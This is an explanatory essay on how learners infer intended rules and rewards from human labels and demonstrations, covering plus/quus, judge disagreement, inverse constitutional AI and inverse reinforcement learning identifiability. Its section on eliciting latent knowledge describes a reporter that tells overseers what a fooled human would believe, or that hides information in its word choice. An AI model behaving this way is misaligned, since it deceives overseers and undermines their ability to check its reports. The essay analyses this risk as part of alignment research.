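Now suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 pairs, the shorter answer is more informative. If the annotator follows "prefer more informative" 70% of the time, we expect them to choose the more informative answer in 35 of these pairs and the longer one in 15. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{50 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 3.2$, so splits from 29–21 to 41–9 would be unsurprising. A 35–15 split is $(0.7/0.3)^{20}$, or about 23 million, times as probable under the informative rule as under the length rule. A majority of the 50 labels would favour the wrong rule in only about one in 1,000 such data sets.

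If the rules disagree on only five of the 1,000 labelled pairs, the majority of those five labels favours the wrong rule 16% of the time. The other 995 labels don't help distinguish the rules, though more labels on pairs where they disagree would still settle the question. Econometricians call this weak identification, which means that the answer is fixed in principle but the data contain little information about it.

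Overall accuracy can hide the difference between the rules. When they disagree on 50 pairs, the true rule matches about 70% of all the labels and the false one about 68%. If we measured the two accuracies on separate samples of 1,000 labels, each would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so we could easily miss the 2-point gap. Comparing the rules on the pairs where they disagree is much better.

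Relabelling the five informative pairs ten times each would give 50 useful labels, but the five pairs might not be typical. If one of the short answers happens to be rude, the annotator may reject it all ten times for that reason. New pairs average out such accidents. At five useful pairs per 1,000, a learner that collects pairs at random needs about 10,000 to find 50 useful ones, so it should search for useful pairs or write them itself.

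The other 950 pairs are still useful if the annotator switches between the two rules, because they show that labels follow whichever rule is in use 70% of the time. If a share $q$ of the labels uses the informative rule, the informative answer should win $0.3 + 0.4q$ of the disputed pairs. A 28–22 split would then suggest that $q$ is about 0.65, with a wide margin of error because the sample is so small.

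### Plus and quus

A learner can always test one more pair, but it can never test them all. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke built a puzzle on this fact, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that they have always used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines as

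$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On this view, the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, because they have done only a finite number.

The puzzle concerns cases that nobody has asked about. If we ask for 68 + 57 and the person says 125, we have evidence against this version of quus. But another version might differ from addition only above 1,000, and a third only above a million. We can test any particular rival with the right question, but any finite list of questions will leave some rivals that fit all the answers.

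Kripke's sceptic wouldn't accept even the complete feedback law as an answer. People make mistakes, so what they would say doesn't settle what they mean. Someone who says 5 might mean quus, or might mean plus and have made a mistake. Similarly, an annotator who picks the longer answer in 15 of the 50 disputed pairs may be making mistakes, or may be following a more complicated rule perfectly. Repeated labels help identify random mistakes, which would fall on different pairs each time, but they don't help distinguish a deliberate exception from a mistake that the annotator always makes.

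The encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke sets out the sceptic's argument without endorsing it. The main reply he discusses gives up the search for a private fact about what the person meant. As the encyclopedia article *Rule Following* summarises this reply, people treat one another as meaning particular things by their words, and this continuing practice is all there is to meaning. Other people will correct someone who says that 68 + 57 is 5, even though that person hasn't broken a rule in their own head. Many philosophers have questioned whether Wittgenstein could consistently have held this view.

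This reply changes the developer's question from what one annotator privately meant to how people generally apply the guidelines. The new question is easier to investigate, but it has a clear answer only if people mostly agree.

### How differently judges read the same rule

Several recent studies use language models as the judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five models whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%. Unanimity is a demanding test, since five judges who each dissent independently 13% of the time would fail it in about half of all scenarios.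 Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three stronger models to judge responses against OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The scenarios deliberately set one value against another, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations.

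Longer definitions can remove much of this disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives detailed definitions of three kinds of harmful content, with rulings on borderline cases. The definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. These definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with a paragraph-length definition.

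Three people and three language models then read the same documents and labelled 392 conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations on which each group was not unanimous about the user's intent.

| Category | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Some annotators put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, without checking whether it also met the definition of non-violent crime. Others reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the criteria. A developer who assumes that annotators follow the written rule would therefore misinterpret some of their labels. Agreement among the three models is evidence only of consistency, since they could all get a passage wrong in the same way.

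Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by asking a group of people whether the rule permits each of several specific cases. If a share $x$ of the group says yes, the case scores $4x(1-x)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. A 21–9 split scores 0.84. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over the cases.

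They tested this on 20 university speech policies and 20 real controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. Scores from simulated judges had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, and directly asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was did much worse. They also constructed a set of policies in which clear-sounding wording could still lead to disputes. The models' direct ratings put these policies in almost the reverse of the right order. A developer should therefore test guidelines on cases instead of asking whether they sound clear. The developer can then use the cases that divide people to find out how an annotator reads the guidelines.

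### Recovering principles from labels

Sometimes a developer has only the labels and wants to work out what rules could explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, call the result a constitution, a short list of principles such as "select the more polite output". Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
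2. The method groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model decides which answer each principle favours in every pair, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. The method drops principles that don't help to predict the labels or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

The researchers test the constitution by having a language model read it and try to reproduce the original labels. They wrote constitutions from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one because it already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether the principles are right. For a better test, they reversed every label. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the reversed labels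 without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles must have contained information about the labels.

The principles may still not be the ones that the annotators used. Some constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels recommended verbose answers. In a larger analysis, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of the labels in Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes, and applied to 97% of the pairs. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the AlpacaEval annotators consciously preferred verbosity, and note that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Annotators who wanted more information would also have often picked the longer answer.

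Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found two very different constitutions that do about equally well. They applied the method to conversations from the PRISM data set, using two language models. One model's constitution reproduced 65.7% of the held-out labels and the other's 66.0%. The first included principles about understanding the user's concerns and the context of relationships. The second favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice, such as how to manage cash flow. The researchers chose these two runs because their accuracies were close, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

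The two constitutions are equally accurate, but they may fit different labels. Each gets about a third of the labels wrong. If they made their mistakes on different pairs, they would disagree about roughly two thirds of the data, and comparing them on those pairs could show which rule works better for which kind of conversation. The labels would be unable to separate them only if they made the same predictions everywhere.

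A list of principles also doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole constitution with a simple majority vote among its principles. The two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time, and rewriting the principles for clarity raised this to 78%. When two models judged the same original principle and both thought it applied, they favoured the same answer 72% of the time, while one model asked twice favoured the same answer both times in 81% of cases. Much of the disagreement between models would therefore remain even if they read the principle in the same way, because each model's own answers vary when it is asked again.

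### Features that predict the labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the differences between answers instead of asking a language model to explain each choice. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length fixed.

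The researchers applied this to seven data sets. The features had an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. On one data set, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is some evidence that the features reflect people's reasons, although the choice-blindness experiment showed that people can explain choices they never made.

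The regression can separate a feature such as informativeness from length only if the two sometimes vary independently. Movva and colleagues make a related point about measurable preferences. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, we can't tell from the labels which kind people prefer.

In the Community Alignment data set, they found that emphasising sustainability made an answer 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. The annotators might dislike environmental advice, or they might dislike advice that doesn't answer the question. About 75% of them described their politics as centre or left, and when the researchers read the examples, sustainability generally wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels could still penalise an emphasis on sustainability when a user asks how to reduce a factory's emissions. Labels for prompts like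 that would help distinguish the two explanations.

Choosing informative pairs also helped the researchers learn whether individual annotators preferred paragraphs or bullet points. With only a few conversations per person, choosing those where the answers differed most in format improved predictions more than choosing at random. The gains were small, about one percentage point of AUC with 16 conversations per person.

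### Asking for the rule or recording it

The annotator who labelled the 1,000 pairs could say whether length or informativeness decided each choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people which features matter as well as which option they prefer. In simulations, this produced more accurate rewards from fewer examples, especially when only a few features mattered. The simulated user always answered correctly, but real annotators may not know which feature decided their choice.

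*Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds constitutions from reasons and values that people express in their own words. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the result to a constitution produced with Findeis and colleagues' method. This is evidence that people endorse the principles, but it doesn't show whether the principles explain their earlier labels.

Another option is to record the rule when creating the label. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) stores the attributes of each prompt and response together with the rules that turn them into a preference, and it could reproduce all 465 retained labels from these records. The records show which rule produced each label, but the recorded attributes may still be wrong, and people might disagree with the resulting preferences.

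### Two reporters

Two rules can also agree on every label when the supervisor is teaching an AI system to answer questions truthfully. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Someone could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The model may represent the theft internally, because predicting the video requires keeping track of what happened, but a person watching the video wouldn't know about it.

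The developer therefore trains a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal state. People watch videos of situations they understand, answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and use their answers as training labels. Two reporters would fit these labels perfectly:

- The direct translator reports what the model represents as true.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

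The two rules disagree only when the person would be fooled, and those are the cases where the developer most needs the truth.

Labelling the cases where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree doesn't help the way it did with length and informativeness. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and are fooled in 20 of them, as the evaluators of the robot hand sometimes were. The direct translator matches 980 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator. If the developer identifies and removes the 20 wrong labels, the two reporters fit the remaining labels equally well.

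The developer could correct those 20 labels with a second camera. This would count against a reporter that imitates someone watching the first camera, but a reporter that imitates someone watching both would still fit. The labels would not distinguish that reporter from a truthful one, though the two would give different answers when both cameras are misleading. As with plus and quus, each new test can rule out one rival rule and leave another.

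Another idea is to choose the simpler reporter. This would favour plus over quus, but here it could favour the wrong one, because the model's representation of the world might be very hard to translate into human terms, and predicting what a person would believe might be easier. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discuss proposals from a contest on this problem, allow for cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

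Another proposal discussed in the contest results is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose the diamond is safe in 90% of videos of a certain kind, but people watching them always say it is safe. The human simulator would always say "safe", while the direct translator would say "stolen" in the 10% of cases where that is true. A reward for variety would seem to favour the direct translator.

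But a third reporter could say "stolen" in a random 10% of these cases, using details of the model's internal state as a source of randomness. Its answers would vary just as much, but when the diamond had been stolen, it would still say "safe" 90% of the time. On questions where people are certain and correct, it would match their labels, so the reward for variety can't separate it from the direct translator. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, the randomised version can be simpler too.

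Another proposal makes the model depend on the reporter's answers to predict the video. A reporter that gave only human beliefs would leave out the theft, making the predictions less accurate. But training might instead produce a reporter that gives the human answer and encodes the missing information in its choice of words.

These counterexamples show that a training method could select the wrong reporter, not that it usually would. They matter because the Alignment Research Center wants a method that works even in the worst case, and none of the proposals above is guaranteed to. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a lack of "surefire ways" to understand what trained models believe, and notes that the most common approach is still some version of asking the model what it thinks. Without an independent way to check the answer, a developer can't tell which of the two reporters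 produced it.

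## A teacher demonstrates, and the goal is unknown

A supervisor can also show the learner what to do instead of judging what it did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations. If the learner knows the reward, it can work out what to do in situations the teacher never demonstrated, which it couldn't do by only copying the teacher.

Suppose the learner knows how the teacher plans, including how patient they are and how often they make mistakes. It is uncertain only about what the teacher thinks the task is.

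A driver stops every morning at a corner where a bank and a café stand side by side, and the learner sees only where the car stops. After 300 trips, "wants cash" and "wants coffee" explain every trip equally well, so the two-world bound applies. In a town where the bank and the café are a mile apart, even one trip can help distinguish them. If the driver goes to the place they want 90% of the time, one trip to the bank favours "wants cash" by 9 to 1, and three such trips favour it by 729 to 1. Trips in another town where the bank and the café share a corner would add no evidence about which one the driver wants.

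The driver may also want both. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that walks through a grid to square $x$ and passes square $y$ on the way. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps $y$ is too, but less so. Moving the walls can show which is true and how much $y$ is worth. Suppose the agent settles at $y$, four steps away, when $x$ is eleven steps away in another direction. With a discount factor of 0.8, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of $x$.

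### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Researchers often assume that the teacher maximises the return plus a bonus for varying their actions. Let $V(s)$ be the total that this teacher expects from state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. With the size of the bonus set to 1, the teacher takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)\big).$$

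Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

A long enough record reveals the policy $\pi$ and where each action leads, but not $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function $v$ can take its place. For any $v$, the formula defines a reward for which $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The exponentials of these numbers, summed over the actions, equal $e^{v(s)}$ because the action probabilities add up to 1. A value function must satisfy this condition, and only one function does when $\gamma$ is below 1. So a teacher with this reward has the value function $v$ and follows the policy $\pi$.

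Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

For example, suppose the driver is either at home or in town, and each hour chooses where to spend the next one. From either place, they choose town 80% of the time. Their discount factor is 0.9. If $d$ is the difference $v(\text{town}) - v(\text{home})$, and we set the reward for staying at home to zero, the formula gives these rewards:

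| What the driver likes | $d$ | Stay home | Drive to town | Stay in town | Drive home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing town | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Being in town | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| The drive home | 10 | 0 | −7.61 | 2.39 | 10 |

The last row reproduces the observed 80%, although it looks absurd. At home, driving to town carries a penalty of 7.61 and leads to a place worth 10 more, or 9 after discounting. Driving is therefore better than staying by 1.39, which gives odds of $e^{1.39}$, or about 4 to 1, and so a probability of 80%. The same calculation gives 80% in every row and from either place.

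A learner could assume that reward depends only on where the driver is, which leaves only the middle row. The data can contradict this assumption. If the driver set out for town 80% of the time but stayed there only 60% of the time, no reward of that kind would fit. But when one does fit, as here, that doesn't show that the driver cares about being in town.

For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one step, the formula loses its last term because there is no next state. The only remaining unknown is $v(s)$, a free constant for each prompt, which comparisons of two answers also leave undetermined. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that learning from demonstrations in this way is limited because the learner has to know every option that was available. Someone who writes an example answer has considered only a few of the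 possible answers.

### Watching the teacher somewhere else

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity concerns only how we write the reward down. For example, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the optimal behaviour in any environment. They also put in this category the reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any record. Experimental ambiguity is all the remaining ambiguity, such as whether the goal is the bank or the café, and the right experiments can remove it.

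The proof assumes a perfectly optimal teacher whose rewards depend on the state, and an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the teacher stay or switch within each pair. Each such environment halves the candidates for the best state, so ten environments find the best of 1,000 states, and ten more find the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds seven times places each reward to within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best. About 27 environments are therefore enough, and this number grows logarithmically with the number of states.

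Real experimenters have less freedom. If they can only build walls in a grid, Amin and Singh suggest choosing the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. In their 2016 simulations, where the highest reward was 10, the best method using a single maze still had an error above 5 on its worst-estimated square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the approach for generalising to new tasks, and notes that the ambiguity remains in a single environment even when the person works with the robot and actively helps it learn the reward.

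Two environments can be enough for a noisily optimal teacher. Suppose two teachers share a reward function but differ in their discount factors, or in where their actions lead. The formula must give the same reward for both, so

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)} = \big(v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]\big) - \big(v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]\big).$$

The left side is known, and each state-action pair supplies one linear equation. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations identify the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that otherwise one can change the reward differently in each environment, without changing the teacher's behavior, and get the same false reward in both.

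Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a computable test. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. For each action, they place $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ beside $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$, then stack the results. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank $2n - 1$. This is one less than the number of unknown values, $2n$, because no behaviour reveals the constant.

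The driver's two states require a rank of 3, and either of two changes achieves it. One is to watch someone with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. The other is to watch the driver during roadworks, when three out of four attempts to reach town end back at home. The three rewards then predict different behaviour:

| What the driver likes | Less patient driver: chooses town | Roadworks: sets out for town | Roadworks: stays in town |
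|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing town | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Being in town | 68% | 70% | 97% |
| The drive home | 7% | 8% | almost 100% |

A driver who likes being in town rarely leaves during roadworks, because it is so hard to get back.

The two settings also need to differ enough to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, someone who likes being in town would choose town 79.8% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who likes choosing it. Separating those figures by two standard errors takes about 100,000 decisions. This is again weak identification, which checking the rank alone doesn't reveal. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for transition probabilities estimated from data. The matrix must be further from losing rank than estimation error could explain.

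In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem with ten states and five actions. With one teacher, whose discount factor was 0.95, the learner reproduced the teacher's policy almost perfectly from each of six starting points but didn't find the true reward. Adding a teacher with a discount factor of 0.25 cut the errors to about a tenth. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares by varying either the discount factor or how often moves went astray.

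These experiments used exact policies and simulated teachers. With people, the learner would have to know that both teachers have the same goal and know each teacher's discount factor, which is hard to measure. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person in different surroundings, which makes it more plausible that the goal stays the same but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a driver may want coffee in their home town but need cash in an unfamiliar one.

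### Which ambiguities are harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group reward functions by the data they produce and, separately, by the result they give in the intended use, then compare the two groupings. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result.

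By this test, the ambiguity left by a noisily optimal teacher is harmless for planning in the same environment. Changing $v$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, averaged over the states $s'$ it could lead to, which researchers call potential shaping. Over a whole course of behaviour, the discounted terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every plan from that state changes in value by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. A robot trained on any of the driver's three rewards would go to town and stay there.

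A perfectly optimal teacher leaves more ambiguity, because they never make the mistakes that would show how much better one action is than another. Any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits their policy. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is also harmless for planning in the same environment. But a record of the teacher's journeys gives little information about places they never visit, so a robot that starts in one of those places may have no reliable guide.

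Ambiguity about a reward can be harmless in one environment but cause mistakes in another. Suppose the driver likes being in town, but the robot has learned the reward of someone who likes the drive home. The robot behaves correctly on a clear road. During roadworks, attempts to reach town usually fail, and each one carries a penalty of 7.61 under the learned reward. Trying until it succeeds has an expected return of −6.9, so the robot stays at home. Under the driver's real reward, attempts carry no penalty, so the robot should keep trying.

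The problem is worse if the reward can depend on where a step leads. On a clear road, a driver who sets out for town never ends up back at home, so the demonstrations don't limit the reward for that outcome. The learner could give it 1,000 points, and the robot would then seek out roadworks. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned reward can take any average value and still fit the data. The guarantees for two environments avoid this problem by assuming that reward depends only on the state and the action.

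A reward doesn't always have to be fully identified before it can be used in a new environment, though. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned in two environments is safe to use in a third exactly when watching a teacher in the third would not rule out any more candidate rewards.

The driver can't affect the rain, so a bonus for every rainy hour would never change what they do, and the learner couldn't detect it however many towns it watched. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. In their simulated grid with wind from four directions, the reward stayed ambiguous even with many teachers. Yet the reward learned from four teachers with different wind patterns also gave the right policy for other patterns. The rain bonus would matter only for a robot that could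 influence how much rain it gets, for example by choosing between a wet town and a dry one.

Noisy comparisons of short clips can also help. Skalse and colleagues show that they identify the reward for every possible step if the evaluator compares clips by partial return. Asked to compare an hour spent driving home with an hour spent at home, someone who likes choosing town would pick each clip half the time, while someone who likes being in town would pick the drive 82% of the time. If the evaluator also considered where each clip ends, the answers would again depend on the unknown $V$.

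### Choosing well without knowing the reward

Sometimes a robot must act without further feedback. Suppose it has to run the driver's errand in the town where the bank and the café are far apart, and the right stop is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot picks one reward function that fits the demonstrations and acts on it, it may choose the wrong stop and get 0. But if there is also a petrol station with a cash machine and a coffee counter, worth 0.8 to either kind of driver, the robot can go there and lose only 0.2 in either case, although neither reward function ranks the petrol station first.

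Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this a general method. Each piece of feedback restricts the possible rewards, and the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ contains those that satisfy every restriction. The intended use supplies a set of possible outputs $x$, such as policies, numbers or reward functions, and a loss $L(r,x)$ for choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. The learner chooses

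$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

If the true reward is in the feasible set, the loss can't exceed this worst case, and no other choice has a better guarantee. The worst-case loss also measures how much uncertainty the feedback leaves for this particular use. If it is too high, the developer knows before deployment that the feedback isn't good enough. When the output is itself a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set, meaning the feedback has already ruled it out as the true reward.

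Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one use, estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. It accepts demonstrations, comparisons of policies, and comparisons of whole courses of behaviour. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint, so the worst-case error is half the distance between the two differences.

In a small simulation, a person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner has six pieces of feedback and must estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the feedback is consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while a learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by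 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner can't tell from this feedback which policy Alice prefers.

With finite data, Lazzati and Metelli prove that Rob-ReL's error is at most $\epsilon$ above the best possible worst case, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It also estimates that worst case to within $\epsilon$. Apart from constants and some logarithms, the number of recorded courses of behaviour it needs for each policy is at most

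$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\xi^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the number of steps. Estimating where actions lead in the demonstrators' environments takes more. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 32. For Alice's road, with 12 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, $\epsilon = \xi = 0.1$ gives about a billion before the logarithm. This is an upper limit and the real requirement may be far lower, but the simulation doesn't test it, because the learner there knew the policies exactly.

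The guarantee requires at least one reward to satisfy every piece of feedback by a margin $\xi$. No reward can make a demonstration better than optimal, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that assumes the teacher is optimal. The learner has to allow each teacher some shortfall from the best possible return. A larger allowance enlarges the feasible set and can't reduce the worst-case error.

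The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set. If Alice once steered towards the square by mistake and the learner allowed for too small a shortfall, the learner could exclude her true reward and compute a worst-case error that is too low.

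## A teacher demonstrates, and both goal and biases are unknown

A driver passes a café and then a gym on the way to work, and stops at the café every morning. They may want coffee, or they may want to get fit but give in to temptation whenever they see the café. A robot driving them to work should stop at the café in the first case and carry on to the gym in the second.

When the learner knew how the driver planned, it could learn the driver's goal by watching them drive in a town where the possible goals were far apart. In this case, the café and the gym are in different places, but the learner doesn't know whether the driver's actions serve their goals.

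### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the person's policy $\pi$, and a pair is compatible with that policy if $p(R) = \pi$. To exclude sampling error, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

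They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. To see this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward, but it does rule out some planners. If the teacher stops at a café, for example, the planner can't be one that never stops at cafés.

Every policy has three compatible pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The table shows these pairs for the driver, along with a more sensible explanation based on temptation.

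| Explanation | Café | Gym | How the planner chooses | A robot maximising this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always the café, whatever the rewards | Goes to either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Highest immediate reward | Goes to the café |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Lowest immediate reward | Goes to the gym |
| Tempted | 0.3 | 1 | Overvalues the first stop by a factor of four | Goes to the gym |

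The tempted driver feels the café is worth $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, which is more than the gym's 1. All four drivers stop at the café every morning, so the two-world bound applies to any attempt to tell them apart.

With more situations, the greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each one. A robot trained on it would copy the person, including their mistakes, while a robot trained on the anti-greedy explanation would do anything except what the person does. The anti-greedy robot picks the gym in this example only because there is no other option.

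Caution protects the robot only partly. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the robot can lose 2 by going to the wrong place. If it tosses a coin to decide where to go, it loses 1 on average in the worst case, and any other policy can lose more than that on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy a robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

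### Why more environments need not help

Suppose the learner watches the driver in a hundred towns. We can treat these as one large environment in which the starting state determines the town. The policy then covers all hundred, and the one-line proof still works.

It doesn't help to insist that the driver plans in the same way everywhere. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

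$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

in every town. A coffee lover who always makes the best choice behaves exactly like a coffee hater who always makes the worst one. Unlabelled feedback signals allow a similar reversal. New towns helped in the previous section only because the learner already knew the planner.

### Why preferring simpler explanations need not help

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether these explanations can be rejected for being contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

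Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 100,000 bits to describe. A slightly longer program can apply that pair's planner to its reward to get the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then choosing the highest reward. If these additions take at most 200 bits, every degenerate pair takes at most 100,200 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore always almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Reversing a sensible pair also adds little length, because it takes only two minus signs.

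The size of the additions depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if the conversions never add more than $c$ bits, and their proof covers only such languages. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the driver is the single character "0", which would make it the simplest explanation. Description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. No definition of a reasonable language is generally accepted, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal.

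The argument also depends on the conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Evidence for it includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Researchers can measure how the digits affect prices, but a sensible explanation must also specify which price reflects what the person really wants. Such judgements vary between cultures and within the same person over time. If the policy doesn't contain this information, a sensible explanation has to add it.

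The conjecture matters because small differences in length can greatly change an explanation's probability. A standard simplicity prior halves that probability for each extra bit. If two minus signs add ten bits, the original pair is 1,024 times as probable as its reverse, although Armstrong and Mindermann would count the two as comparably simple. That advantage depends on the language, since one with a shorter command for finding the smallest number than for finding the largest could make the reverse more probable. But if describing a person's biases takes thousands of bits beyond those in the policy, the degenerate pairs are far more probable in any ordinary language.

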